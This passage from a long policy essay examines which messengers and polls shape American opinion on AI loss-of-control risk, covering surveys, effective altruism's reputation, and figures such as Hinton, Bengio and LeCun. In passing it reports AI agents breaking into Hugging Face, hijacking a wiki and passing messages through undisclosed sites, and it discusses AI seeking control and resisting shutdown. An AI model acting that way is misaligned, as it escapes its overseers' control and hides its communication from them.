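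A much larger shift appeared at Harvard on 11 March 2026, when Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, so the audience could expect his message. He talked for 13 minutes, answered objections from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event.

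The average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because respondents chose between broad ranges and the median person moved up by one range. Of the 89 respondents, 54 did not change their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. Among the 15 who had heard little about the subject, nine went up and none went down. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two went down and none went up.

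About 180 people attended, all of whom had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. There was no control group, people who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. Still, the newcomers' answers are a useful correction to the legislator's reasoning, which counted a warning only as a recommendation. Soares gave reasons, and a listener can weigh those even if the speaker would have given the same talk regardless.

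### News outlets and disputed reputations

Some older tests used real news items featuring famous people. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers, showed 350 Americans one of seven items each, with 50 people per item. It asked them to list possible causes of human extinction before and after, and counted how many added AI or moved it up the list. The share was 52% for an article in The Economist, and 48% each for a CNN interview with Russell, a CNBC item about the psychologist Gary Marcus, and Yudkowsky's demand in Time that AI development be shut down. It was about 30% for two items from Fox News.

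One of the Fox items reported Geoffrey Hinton's remark that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable". Its readers raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by about four points on average, compared with 11 for readers of Yudkowsky's essay. Reputation alone does not explain the gap, since Hinton is a celebrated scientist and Yudkowsky a campaigner. Yudkowsky argued for his claim in a whole essay, while Fox reported a hedged remark. Participants also trusted Fox less, with 55% to 62% expressing some trust in it, compared with more than 80% for the other outlets.

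*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes an earlier round that tested ten items on 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware of the risk, depending on the item. A CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking did especially well, and Geoffrey Miller suggested in the discussion below the post that Hawking's scientific reputation and lack of political baggage might explain it. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well, and that most of the clip was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, an excellent speaker. Kraus's objection is a good one, because with only one clip per speaker, a smooth interview and a trusted name could produce the same result.

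These samples may also be a poor guide to conservatives. Both rounds recruited through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and Peter Wildeford warned in the same discussion that 74% of its users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The samples are also dated. In April 2023, only about 12% of participants mentioned AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any material, while Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports far higher awareness.

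### Changing only the speaker, or removing the name

The cleanest experiment on how the speaker affects messages about AI concerns electricity and carbon emissions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) preregistered their predictions and surveyed 2,142 American adults. Some read that AI helps the environment, others read that AI harms it, and a control group read neither message. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist.

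The content of the message had a large effect on people's views, while the speaker had very little. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable message raised people's rating of AI's environmental effect by about 21 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29. The unfavourable message lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. Of the many outcomes the three economists measured, the speaker detectably affected only one, the wish to own a refrigerator with AI in it.

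This is some evidence against expecting much from new messengers, and it suggests that one respectable speaker is about as good as another. But scientists and journalists are both ordinary sources for a claim about energy use, so the experiment doesn't show whether a distrusted source like Pravda would do harm, or whether a surprising one, like a Republican contradicting his party, would do better.

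Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, instead showed quotations to almost 6,200 Americans without naming the speakers. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws. Among voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against the working man. Fewer agreed with the quotations in favour of AI: 38% with Altman's, 35% with David Sacks's and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's.

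The Pope's words did well without his name, although a request for moral discernment is easy to agree with. No second group saw the same quotations with names attached, so the survey cannot measure how the Pope's or Hawley's name would affect agreement. None of the five passages was about losing control of AI. In another part of the survey, Toscano and Stone described candidates with positions on AI and randomly varied whether respondents were told the candidate was a Democrat or a Republican. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children. This part measured how a position affects support for a politician, so it does not show whether hearing a position from a politician changes belief in it.

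### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given people the same loss-of-control warning from different speakers, or to have told some of them about a speaker's ties to effective altruism. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. It could use the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Hinton, Mullen, Moore and Bannon all signed, so an experimenter could credit it to any of them without deceiving anyone. Other participants would read the same words credited to an AI safety group's employee who had also signed, or with no name at all.

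The experimenter would also vary what participants learn about the organiser. Some would learn nothing. Some would read that the Future of Life Institute convened the signatories and once took money from a foundation that funds work on AI risk. A third group would read the same sentence with "effective altruist" before "foundation". Four comparisons would then separate effects that existing tests mix together.

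| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Admiral against no name | What a respected outsider adds |
| Safety-group employee against no name | What an expected speaker costs |
| Funder mentioned against not mentioned | What disclosing the money costs |
| "Effective altruist" included against left out | What the label itself costs |

Such a study would need to be large, because field evidence on surprising speakers suggests gains of only a few percentage points. Suppose about half of readers agree with the warning, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two speakers at the usual 5% significance level. Each speaker then needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² readers, or nearly 1,600 for a difference of five points. Testing whether disclosure removes a five-point advantage requires about 3,100 readers in each of four groups, or 12,500 altogether,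 because the random error in all four groups adds up. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than 10,000 people, so a study of this size is feasible.

Participants should answer separate questions about the danger and about policy, because the July focus groups supported the policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Participants should also answer the same questions again some weeks later, because the advantage of a trusted or surprising speaker had largely faded by then in the experiments of Hovland and Weiss and of Berinsky.

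The harder problem is finding the right participants. Many Americans may never have heard of effective altruism, in which case the label would have little effect on them, even if it influenced Senate aides. An experiment with 200 congressional staff, split evenly between two versions, could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Each aide would therefore have to judge several warnings on different subjects, with the speaker and the disclosure varied at random for each, to produce a total of a thousand or more answers.

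## Whom Americans say they trust on AI

No experiment has yet varied only the speaker, so the best available evidence is what people tell pollsters about whom they would believe. The most direct question is in a survey that the Future of Life Institute published on 19 October 2025, three days before its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents ranked AI researchers at universities and international bodies highest as sources of guidance on AI safety, followed by AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 69% named researchers or international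 bodies, and AI companies and their leaders scored much lower.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fit the top category, and Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, arguably fits the second too. But the third category, researchers at nonprofits, includes many people AI safety groups already employed. Respondents trusted such researchers fairly well, based only on a job description that mentioned no funder or movement.

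One respondent in five trusted nobody. The share was 29% among conservatives and 31% among Republican women, two groups that safety organisations needed to reach once Republicans controlled Washington. Republican women probably made up a few hundred of the 2,000 respondents, which would put the margin of error on their figure at about five points, so the gap is likely to be real. The share was also high, at 30%, among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, and people who opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions were more likely to trust no one than people who supported it. The survey's written findings don't mention soldiers or clergy, so they offer no evidence on whether a retired admiral or a pastor might reach these people where a professor would not.

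### Who comes first depends on who is listed

A Fox News poll in December 2025 gave a very different ranking. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. These answers total roughly 99%, so scientists cannot have been among the options. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first, government regulators second, independent scientific organisations third and technology companies fourth. The two questions differ in other ways, but much of industry's lead in the Fox poll may be due to the lack of a more trusted option.

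Scientists also did best in a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults conducted from 27 to 30 May 2026. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. When respondents were asked to choose between an AI company's chief executive and their own member of Congress on how to regulate AI, 34% chose the member, 26% chose the executive, and 40% were unsure. People who used AI several times a day preferred the executive by 44% to 34%.

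The network, a forum for government and industry, released these figures on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those sponsors are a reason for caution about how the network chose and presented its questions. But with such sponsors, the network had little to gain from announcing that people distrust AI executives, which by Calvert's reasoning makes the finding more believable.

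Polls by different organizations find distrust of AI executives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Morning Consult's earlier figure was 13%, but the drop may be due more to different questions than to a change of opinion over the summer. Both polls are consistent with the Engagious focus groups, in which warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to convince conservatives.

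Politicians fare little better. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found in October 2026 that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, interviewed people between 1 and 5 October. Its *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported a small advantage for Democrats on the issue, but many respondents trusted neither party or were unsure. Gallup (2026), which asks every year about institutions in general, found in June that 9% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in Congress, compared with 20% for large technology companies.

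The scientists' lead is less secure among Republicans, whom safety groups have found hardest to reach. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in January that the partisan gap in trust in scientists was far wider than before the COVID-19 pandemic. A list headed by two professors may therefore do well with Americans overall but much less well with Republicans.

### Generals and clergy

For the military, the closest evidence is several years old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, surveyed 2,000 Americans on whom they trusted to build AI. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports that university researchers came first with 50%, followed by the US military with 49%. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants retired officers as signatories, but trusting the armed forces to build a technology is different from believing a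 former officer who wants to prohibit one. Someone who trusts the military with AI might even conclude that the Pentagon should have superintelligence first.

No pollster appears to have asked Americans in 2026 whether they would trust retired officers or clergy as guides on AI. Gallup asks about confidence in the military and organised religion, but only in general. When Morning Consult asked which professions AI could acceptably replace, only 7% of respondents chose clergy, compared with 12% for members of Congress. This suggests that people want human clergy, but they could still ignore what clergy say about AI.

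Even good poll figures on trust in generals or clergy would measure their reputation, not the effect of their message. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the more trusted sources were also more persuasive. In Benegal and Scruggs's study, Republicans' corrections worked better than scientists', though the public probably doesn't trust Republican politicians more than scientists on the climate. Trust polls measure how people feel about a type of speaker before hearing the message, so they miss the effect of a speaker saying something unexpected.

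### Worry and priority

Far more Americans say they are worried about AI than say they trust anyone to guide them on it. How many say they are worried depends heavily on the question asked. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, covers 1,007 likely voters. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. The table compares their results with Quinnipiac's and with a Politico figure that Nolan and Forlini reported in Fortune.

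| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | Agree that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
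| Jain, 29 May–3 June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Jain, 29 May–3 June | AI is one of my two most important issues | 6% |

The 84% is the only figure that refers to loss of control by name, but it is also the weakest evidence. The statement combines a claim about danger with a demand on Congress, so someone who cares about only one of them may agree to the whole. People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. Jain's poll asked whether extinction was likely, and 27% of voters said it was. Almost all of them, 25% of the electorate, left AI off their list of top issues and ranked at least two other problems above it.

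Wording can also hide a difference between the parties. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed with the statement on loss of control. But in a September poll by The Economist and YouGov, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Republicans will agree that there is a problem, but far fewer of them than Democrats feel strongly about it, and a populist messenger might hope to change how strongly they feel.

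Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more feared people using them to do so. A messenger who wants a receptive audience therefore has a reason to talk about misuse, which is one way the argument about loss of control can be left out.

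Nolan and Forlini suggested that the administration's social media campaign against effective altruism might have backfired, citing the Politico figure as a sign that sentiment against AI had grown since the campaign began. The dates do not support this. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was already reporting the poll on 16 September, after warnings from industry figures. A single poll taken around then cannot measure a reaction to the campaign. Over the following weeks, opinion of AI improved from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in Navigator's September survey to 46% and 45% in early October.

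### Polls that the campaigners paid for

Safety groups publish many of the polls on AI policy, and the timing can be part of the campaign. On 21 May 2026, President Trump postponed signing an order that would have let companies voluntarily submit powerful models for government testing before release. The next day FLI released a poll of Republican voters. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release to make sure they are safe, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat. The second question, at least in that summary, assumes that the model is a threat, and few Republicans would favor releasing such a model.

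The AI Policy Institute's survey three weeks later is a useful check because its analysts asked about similar policies in several ways. Among Republicans, 72% supported mandatory safety testing before release, 66% a formal review process and 65% national-security testing by the government. The sample included only about 339 Republicans, so each figure could be off by around seven points, and FLI's 79% is high but consistent with these results. Among all voters, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question.

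Both organisations want more regulation, and an industry group could no doubt write questions that produced lower numbers. Still, the AI Policy Institute included some opposing arguments in its questions, and voters overall preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The majority for testing is probably real, though its exact size depends on who writes the question. As in the Engagious tests, support for a policy is weak evidence of whether voters accept the argument about loss of control.

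### Few people recognise effective altruism

The best data on how many Americans have heard of effective altruism come from a survey of about 5,600 adults, run between February and April 2025 by Rethink Priorities, a research group with close links to the movement. About 12% would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When the researchers required people to explain effective altruism, only 1% to 2% showed any real knowledge of it. An earlier analysis, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, made the same correction to a poll that had put familiarity at 22%.

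Most Americans don't recognize the names of effective altruism's institutions and leaders. Only 4% claimed to have heard of Open Philanthropy, and about as many claimed to have heard of William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, as of an invented person. So in early 2025, a news story linking a warning about AI to Open Philanthropy would have given most Americans no reason to distrust the speaker.

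Among those who did know the movement, 65% to 70% viewed it favourably and 20% to 28% unfavourably. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose ideas helped to inspire it, made a similar claim in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (October 2026), citing The Economist for majority support among people familiar with its tenets. The Rethink Priorities survey would have included only 50 to 110 such people, and many of them presumably learned about the movement because its ideas appealed to them. Those who had also heard of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's failed exchange, rated the movement significantly lower.

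The researchers then described the movement, mentioning AI as one of its concerns, to people who had not heard of it. Of these, 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. Republicans were less positive than Democrats (50% against 67%), and their opinion had fallen since the previous summer. The description was favourable, saying that the movement used "reasoning and evidence" to do good. These results also predate the attacks that Trump officials made on the movement by name in 2026. Many more people may recognise it now, and most of them will have heard about it from its opponents.

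Awareness of effective altruism was highest among people aged 25 to 45, rose with income and education, was two to three times higher among men than women, and was higher still among graduates of elite universities. A fair number of Senate aides and Washington reporters fit that description, and some of them also read Politico's coverage of the fellows Open Philanthropy funded. The label could therefore lose a speaker a meeting on Capitol Hill even if it means nothing to voters back home.

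No published poll appears to have asked members of Congress or their aides whom they trust on AI, or what they think of effective altruism. One survey covers national security professionals, but they don't vote on bills. Members do read polls of their constituents, and a Republican senator who sees that 79% of Republican voters want testing has some political cover for supporting it. If he also sees that only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, he may feel free to leave the matter to his staff.

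## The Turing laureates: Hinton and Bengio

Polls usually find that Americans trust university scientists most on AI, and the two best-known scientists warning about loss of control are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind almost all of today's AI. In deep learning, a network with many layers of simple units learns from examples. Hinton co-wrote the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train such networks, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In 2003 Bengio and his colleagues published a neural network that learned to predict the next word in a text, as today's chatbots do in the first stage of their training. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026) describes Bengio as the most cited scientist alive.

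Their records make it hard to dismiss either man as ignorant of the technology, so both meet one of Lupia's two conditions for a persuasive speaker. The records are weaker evidence about whether people could control systems more capable than themselves, since nobody has done it yet.

### Hinton after Google

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought a small company he had founded with two students. He left in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI (Fourlis, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, HuffPost Greek edition, 2026). In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bengio signed it, but Hinton did not, because he didn't want to criticise AI companies in public while he worked for one.

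Hinton's resignation from Google is weaker evidence of his conviction than it seems, because he gave up relatively little. He was 75, told the BBC that it was time to retire, and said that Google had behaved responsibly. A researcher of 30 with unvested shares would have given up far more. His warning was persuasive mainly because it was surprising. He had spent his career promoting neural networks, often when few others believed in them, and he now said that part of him regretted his life's work. By Calvert's reasoning, it would take strong evidence to make such a man warn against them. Three years later, people on Capitol Hill expect him to warn, so his influence depends more on his arguments.

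One of those arguments is that digital systems can share knowledge faster than people can. Thousands of copies of the same network can each learn from different data and then combine their connection strengths, whereas a person has to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. Another is that a system able to set its own intermediate goals may seek control, because control helps with nearly all of them, even if no one built in a wish for power. Hinton adds that a system much cleverer than people could talk them out of switching it off. In August 2025 he suggested building something like a maternal instinct into AI, because a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

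In December 2024 Hinton told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. Earlier that year he had said that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he gave the lower range to account for the views of people he knew who thought the risk was smaller. LeCun, who once worked in his laboratory, is presumably one of them. A senator who lowers that range further because LeCun disagrees may therefore be counting LeCun's opinion twice.

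Hinton's recent appearances in Washington have been with Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. The two spoke at Georgetown University on 18 November 2025, and on 16 September 2026 Hinton addressed a private, bipartisan briefing that Sanders organised for senators. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. According to Fourlis, Hinton said as he left that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits. An automatically generated summary above Fourlis's article adds that Hinton proposed requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced models, and that Senator Rand Paul objected because of the possible effect on innovation. If the summary is accurate, at least one sceptical senator objected to the proposal rather than to Hinton's connections.

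Paul could have found some connections to attack. The other two speakers were Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and Ajeya Cotra. Stan calls Cotra an independent researcher who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models at the software platform Hugging Face. That is accurate, but she had also worked for years at Open Philanthropy, at the centre of the network that the label refers to. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, recalled the 2022 analysis she wrote while at Open Philanthropy, which warned that unchecked development would probably end in a "full-blown AI takeover".

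### Bengio as witness, chairman and founder

Bengio testified on 25 July 2023 before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He said that human-level AI, which he had once thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He named four things that governments could influence: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match what people intend, how much intellectual power they have, and what actions they can take in the world. Restricting access mostly guards against misuse, while aligning goals with intentions matters most for preventing loss of control, so a senator concerned about either risk could accurately cite him.

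Later that year governments chose him to lead the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. As chairman he had to represent experts who disagreed, and the edition was guarded about loss of control. He was blunter seven months later in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), where he said "there's a reason" companies were saying "that we're losing control". He called for treaties like those on nuclear weapons and described the destruction of humanity as an "extreme" outcome.

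The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, between the two. Bengio called that kind of autonomous action the central threat. The break-in is evidence that AI systems can act outside human direction. Because people discovered and investigated it, it is much weaker evidence that people could not stop such systems, which is the other half of the definition of loss of control.

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montréal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Companies mostly train AI agents to pursue objectives, and Bengio thinks this is how hidden goals, deception and resistance to shutdown arise. A Scientist AI would have no goals. It would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, and could be used to check an agent's proposed actions. In January 2026 he told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*,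 that this work had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", but admitted that few people who worry about catastrophic risks shared his optimism.

Bengio's optimism in January and his alarm in the autumn are compatible, because a safe design helps only if companies use it in time. But he now runs an organisation that raises money to solve the problem he warns about, an interest he didn't have when he testified. He gave the AFP interview one day before two governments announced a large grant to that organisation. Calvert's legislator should discount his warnings a little, as with anyone whose job depends on the danger.

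### Money and signatures

Neither Hinton nor Bengio is known as a member of the effective altruism movement or for saying much about it. They are connected to it through statements they signed and, in Bengio's case, research funding.

| | Organiser or funder | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Did not sign | Signed |
| Sentence on extinction, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Signed | Signed |
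| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Signed | Signed |
| Research money | Open Philanthropy and others | None known | For his institute from 2017, for LawZero by 2025 |

Hinton therefore has only the weakest kind of tie, as a speaker at events others organized. Bengio's is stronger because of LawZero's funding. At its launch, LawZero (2025) named its early donors as the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Goldman adds the Gates Foundation. An opponent who called LawZero an effective altruist project could cite accurate facts. Tallinn is especially important because he is the only donor who helps decide FLI policy, as a board member.

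Bengio's alarm about AI does not seem to have come from grant money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to Mila, the Montréal institute he founded, for research on risks from advanced AI. But by his own account he became alarmed only about six years later, after ChatGPT came out, when he began to wonder whether his children would have a future.

Governments may soon be by far Bengio's largest funders. LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, which AFP converted to US$216 million. LawZero had earlier said it had raised a little over US$35 million in total. If the two governments pay the full amount, they will have provided about 86% of the combined total. The British government's AI Security Institute also supports the Scientist AI work. Government funding on this scale would make the effective altruist share small, but it also makes it harder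 to believe LawZero's claim at its launch that its nonprofit structure would insulate it from government and market pressure.

### LeCun, with the same prize

LeCun disagrees with both of them. Goldman reports that he denies today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks, which Hinton and Bengio could partly accept, since they worry mostly about later systems. LeCun has also gone further, telling the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous".

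LeCun argues that the wish to dominate comes from evolution in social animals, not from intelligence, so a clever machine has no reason to want power. This does not answer Hinton's argument about intermediate goals, in which the machine seeks control because control is useful. LeCun has also long argued that language models lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan, and so cannot become the systems that Hinton and Bengio fear. The events of 2026 count against his claim about planning. Stan reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups had found them using at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages. LeCun also compares AI with jet engines, which engineers made safe by refining them over decades. The comparison holds if early failures are small enough to learn from, and much of the three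 men's disagreement is about whether they would be.

A legislator might discount LeCun's view because he had a stake in the matter. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, and a company that builds AI has reasons to prefer fewer rules, so his denial of the risk was partly predictable. But he also kept saying that language models were a dead end while Meta was spending billions on them, an unexpected position for someone protecting his employer's interests.

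Suppose a legislator ignores the arguments and only counts laureates. He begins with a 20% belief that companies are on course to lose control of AI, and he assumes that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are each right 70% of the time and made up their minds independently. Two warnings and one denial should raise his estimate to 37%, as a single warning would. But Hinton and Bengio did not reach their views independently. They have been friends and colleagues for decades, and both became alarmed after the release of ChatGPT. If their warnings amount to one, LeCun's denial cancels it and the legislator stays at 20%.

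### Scientists against scientists in 1963

Opposing experts have weakened a warning in Washington before, in the debate over nuclear testing that ended in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. According to a history quoted in a reader's comment on a blog post by the policy writer Anton Leicht, scientists relied on their expertise to argue for a ban, which left them vulnerable when "equally credentialed scientists" questioned whether a ban was feasible or worth having. Both the treaty and the public image of scientists as objective experts suffered. The physicist Edward Teller led the opposition.

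But the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, and left underground tests legal. One of the experts' main disputes had been whether anyone could detect underground tests. Teller and others said the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern, and Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections would settle such doubts. The United States went on testing underground until 1992. So the experts' opposing arguments offset each other on underground tests, and the rest of the ban passed, helped by public fear of radioactive fallout that scientists could measure in children's teeth.

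If AI policy goes the same way, Congress might adopt measures that make sense whether or not AI could escape human control, such as testing models for help with weapons, and leave out those that depend on that disputed claim. In the autumn of 2026 advocates could point to nothing as widespread as fallout, though the Hugging Face break-in came closest.

The passage quoted under Leicht's post also describes scientists who found they had to support nuclear deterrence before anyone in government would listen to them. Neither Hinton nor Bengio has gone that far, and both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. But Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, explained the LawZero grant by saying it would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). A government could fund Bengio's work for that reason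 without sharing his fear.

### The reply from surveys and from the arguments

Advocates can answer that the three laureates are a tiny sample of the field. In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. LeCun's dismissal is therefore further from the middle of his profession than Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, although the typical respondent also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

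The survey's estimates are shaky. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has also received money from Open Philanthropy, so the survey too can be linked to effective altruism.

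AI researchers have not necessarily studied the question, either. In Field's much smaller survey, which tested whether four readings changed experts' minds, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard term for Hinton's point that control is useful for almost any goal. Many experts on both sides were therefore probably giving an opinion without knowing one of the central arguments.

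The better reply is that Hinton and Bengio give reasons, which listeners can examine for themselves. A prize can help a scientist get a hearing, but it cannot settle a dispute between prizewinners. A senator can instead ask LeCun why control would not be useful to a machine with ordinary goals, or ask Bengio how a Scientist AI could oversee an agent more capable than itself.

### What lawmakers repeat

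Lawmakers can easily mistake a warning about losing control of AI for one about a more familiar problem. Two months before Bengio testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee, Blumenthal read Sam Altman a sentence Altman had written, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs".

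Sanders is the clearest example of a lawmaker relying on the two laureates, though how much of their claim he passes on has varied. His Georgetown event with Hinton was largely about work and inequality. The Hoya, a student newspaper, reported that both men argued AI could hurt working-class people by replacing their jobs. The headline in The National was also about unemployment and the lack of regulation (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). Hinton himself talked about jobs, so Sanders was not solely responsible for any dilution of the claim. On CNN the next month, Sanders concentrated on workers, billionaires and young people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, and he attributed the idea that AI could soon surpass human intelligence to "some experts" (The Washington Times, 2025).

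In 2026 Sanders went further, repeating the laureates' warning as well as their names. Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) describes a long post on X in which he cited Hinton and Bengio for the claim that AI could turn against humanity, a danger he said went well beyond lost jobs or privacy. When he announced the September briefing, he spoke of the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity", a phrase that Curi (2026) also made central to her report in *Scoop*.

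His remedy differed from theirs. The post on X came as he was promoting a bill to pause construction of new data centres. Bengio wants treaties and AI without goals, and Hinton reportedly asked senators for a way to shut systems down. A pause might slow the companies, but it would also appeal to someone who cared only about electricity bills.

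## National security veterans

Sanders and Blumenthal have been Hinton and Bengio's main hosts in the Senate. Neither senator has much sway over Republicans whose first concern about AI is competition with China. Retired officers and former security officials can speak to those Republicans as colleagues. In Lupia's terms, a member of an armed services committee will readily believe that an admiral shares his interests, but may doubt that the admiral knows much about AI.

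### What individual veterans have said

Mike Mullen, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is the most senior of these veterans, but his reasons for signing the *Statement on Superintelligence* are unclear. Hardin quoted about a dozen signatories in FLI's press release, but not Mullen or Susan Rice, who also signed. Signatories didn't have to agree on a reason, so their signatures don't show whether either of them was worried about loss of control.

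Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director on the National Security Council staff, wrote in the same release that developers must not unleash a technology smarter than humanity until they know it "cannot escape human control". He also objected to casting the debate as a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists", the division that the label depends on.

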